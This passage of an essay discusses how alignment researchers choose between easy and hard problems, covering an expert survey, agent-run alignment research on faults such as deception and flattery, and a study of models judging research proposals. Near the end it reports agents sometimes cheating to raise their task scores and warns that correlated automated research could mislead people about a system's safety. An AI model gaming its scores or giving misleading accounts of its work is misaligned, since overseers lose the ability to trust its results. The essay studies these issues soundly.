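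The example also leaves out some connections between problems. If solving an easy problem teaches the group something that improves its chance of solving the hard one, the easy problem is partly a tool. A tool may also help other groups, as ready-made autoencoders did. Its builders may get little of that benefit, much like a lone explorer in the streetlight model.

The same numbers can illustrate how selection could work. Suppose 100 groups take each of the three approaches, all the tools work, and no two groups work on the same hard problem. After two years, a funder renews only the groups that have solved something. It renews about 75 of the groups on easy problems, 4 that attacked a hard problem directly, and 20 that built a tool first. Every group still working on a hard problem loses its funding, including 80 that followed the best strategy and already had a working tool. The funder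 could keep those 80 groups by counting a working tool as a result.

### What experts consider important and tractable

Researchers might avoid a hard problem because they don't think it's important, or because they think it's important but out of reach. In *Expert Survey*, a study by the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about importance and tractability separately. They gave 53 experts a list of 105 research areas and had them rate the ones they knew about. For each area, the experts rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant,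 measurable progress.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and similar behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |

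Alice's problem is on the list, and the eight experts who rated it seem to agree with her that it is important but hard to make progress on. This counts a little against flinching as a general explanation, because these researchers could admit that an important problem was difficult. They might still avoid it when choosing their own work, but the survey did not ask about that.

Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security, while abstract machine-learning theory mostly ranked near the bottom of the list. So the hard problems were not all theoretical, and the security problems may need more money and engineers rather than physicists who can see how to approach them.

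O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two ratings to score how promising each area was. Monitoring agents scored 19.7 and eliciting latent knowledge about 13.8. Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. But they acknowledge that their definition of tractability favours work that produces something measurable within two years. The scale is also too narrow to show large differences in value. In the example with numbers, the hard problem is worth ten times as much as an easy one, but an expert who rates the easy one 4 can give the hard one no more than 5.

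The ratings are rough. Only 53 of the 515 invited experts replied, and some areas in the table had just three or four raters. Many of those invited had published on these areas, so they may have overrated their own subjects. All but one of the 53 considered at least one area both important and tractable.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 experts, also treated importance and cost-effectiveness as different questions. The most cost-effective priorities included shared resources and common procedures for assessing systems, which the field lacks. That fits the argument for spending a year on a tool, especially if many groups can use it.

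### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are now changing which alignment problems are doable. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment has more promising directions than researchers, and that people have to choose between well-specified problems and others. They gave agents the well-specified problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents scored 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. A score of 1 means doing as well as a model trained on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000.

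*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents tried to improve a small open-weight model with two to seven billion weights. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. Each agent could see its own scores and read the other agents' results.

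The score combined several tests of the same fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would get c = 0.5. They then multiplied the values for the n tests and took the nth root. A method that did nothing for one of the tests scored zero overall, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

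The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method did better on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%. The comparison was uneven, because each person had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

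The improvements may have had harmful side effects that the tests could barely detect. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on following exact instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is too new or rare to have a test. Faults that appear only after days of work would also be much slower to study than ones that appear within half an hour. Automation therefore makes measurable problems easier to study, but helps far less with problems like Alice's.

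#### Will measurable problems crowd out the rest?

Agents that reduce the work of solving easy problems could make human researchers either more or less likely to choose hard ones. If agents can solve the five easy problems in the example without help, the group gives up nothing by working on the hard one, so even a 2% chance of success is worth taking. But if the agents need supervision, and a group that supervises them full-time can attempt ten easy problems a year instead of one, the hard problem would look less attractive than before. Over five years, the group could expect 5 × 10 × 0.5 = 25 from the easy problems, compared with 5.9 from the hard problem with a working tool.

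The second outcome assumes that the fiftieth easy problem is worth as much as the first, which is unlikely. As agents solve the most useful measurable problems, the remaining ones should become less valuable, giving people more reason to move on. But funders may not notice if they keep counting solved problems. None of the experiments on automated research tracked what human researchers did with the time they saved, so there is no direct evidence yet of which effect is stronger.

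Agents could also help researchers choose problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for safety research. It showed each model 92 pairs of proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Models often favoured the proposal that answered the original prompt more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that.

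The researchers were not very consistent either. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that people had discussed and felt strongly about. Estimated human agreement was 77% on the final 92 pairs, which also excluded close calls. If experienced researchers often disagree about which of two experimental proposals is better, they will probably find it even harder to agree on whether a whole field is working on the wrong problems. Polling the field's members would therefore be a poor way to find out whether Wentworth is right.

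Poor judgment matters more when agents can produce research faster than people can check it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. According to a summary of the paper, agents share weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake. A reader who treated a hundred of their results as independent confirmation would then be far too confident. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the proposed fixes for flattery used the same basic method. That method worked on the tests, but the result shows that using many agents may add little variety.

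Another approach is to make harder problems measurable. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, asks for tests of tasks that have no single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice. A good test would be a tool that both people and agents could use to make progress on problems that now give them little feedback.

A bad measure of progress would draw researchers toward work that is easy to score rather than work that matters. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which researchers at Arcadia Impact gave agents alignment tasks with scores to improve. The scores often failed to capture the purpose of the task, and agents sometimes cheated to raise them. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of dense technical changes, and people who looked through the records often misunderstood what the agents had done.
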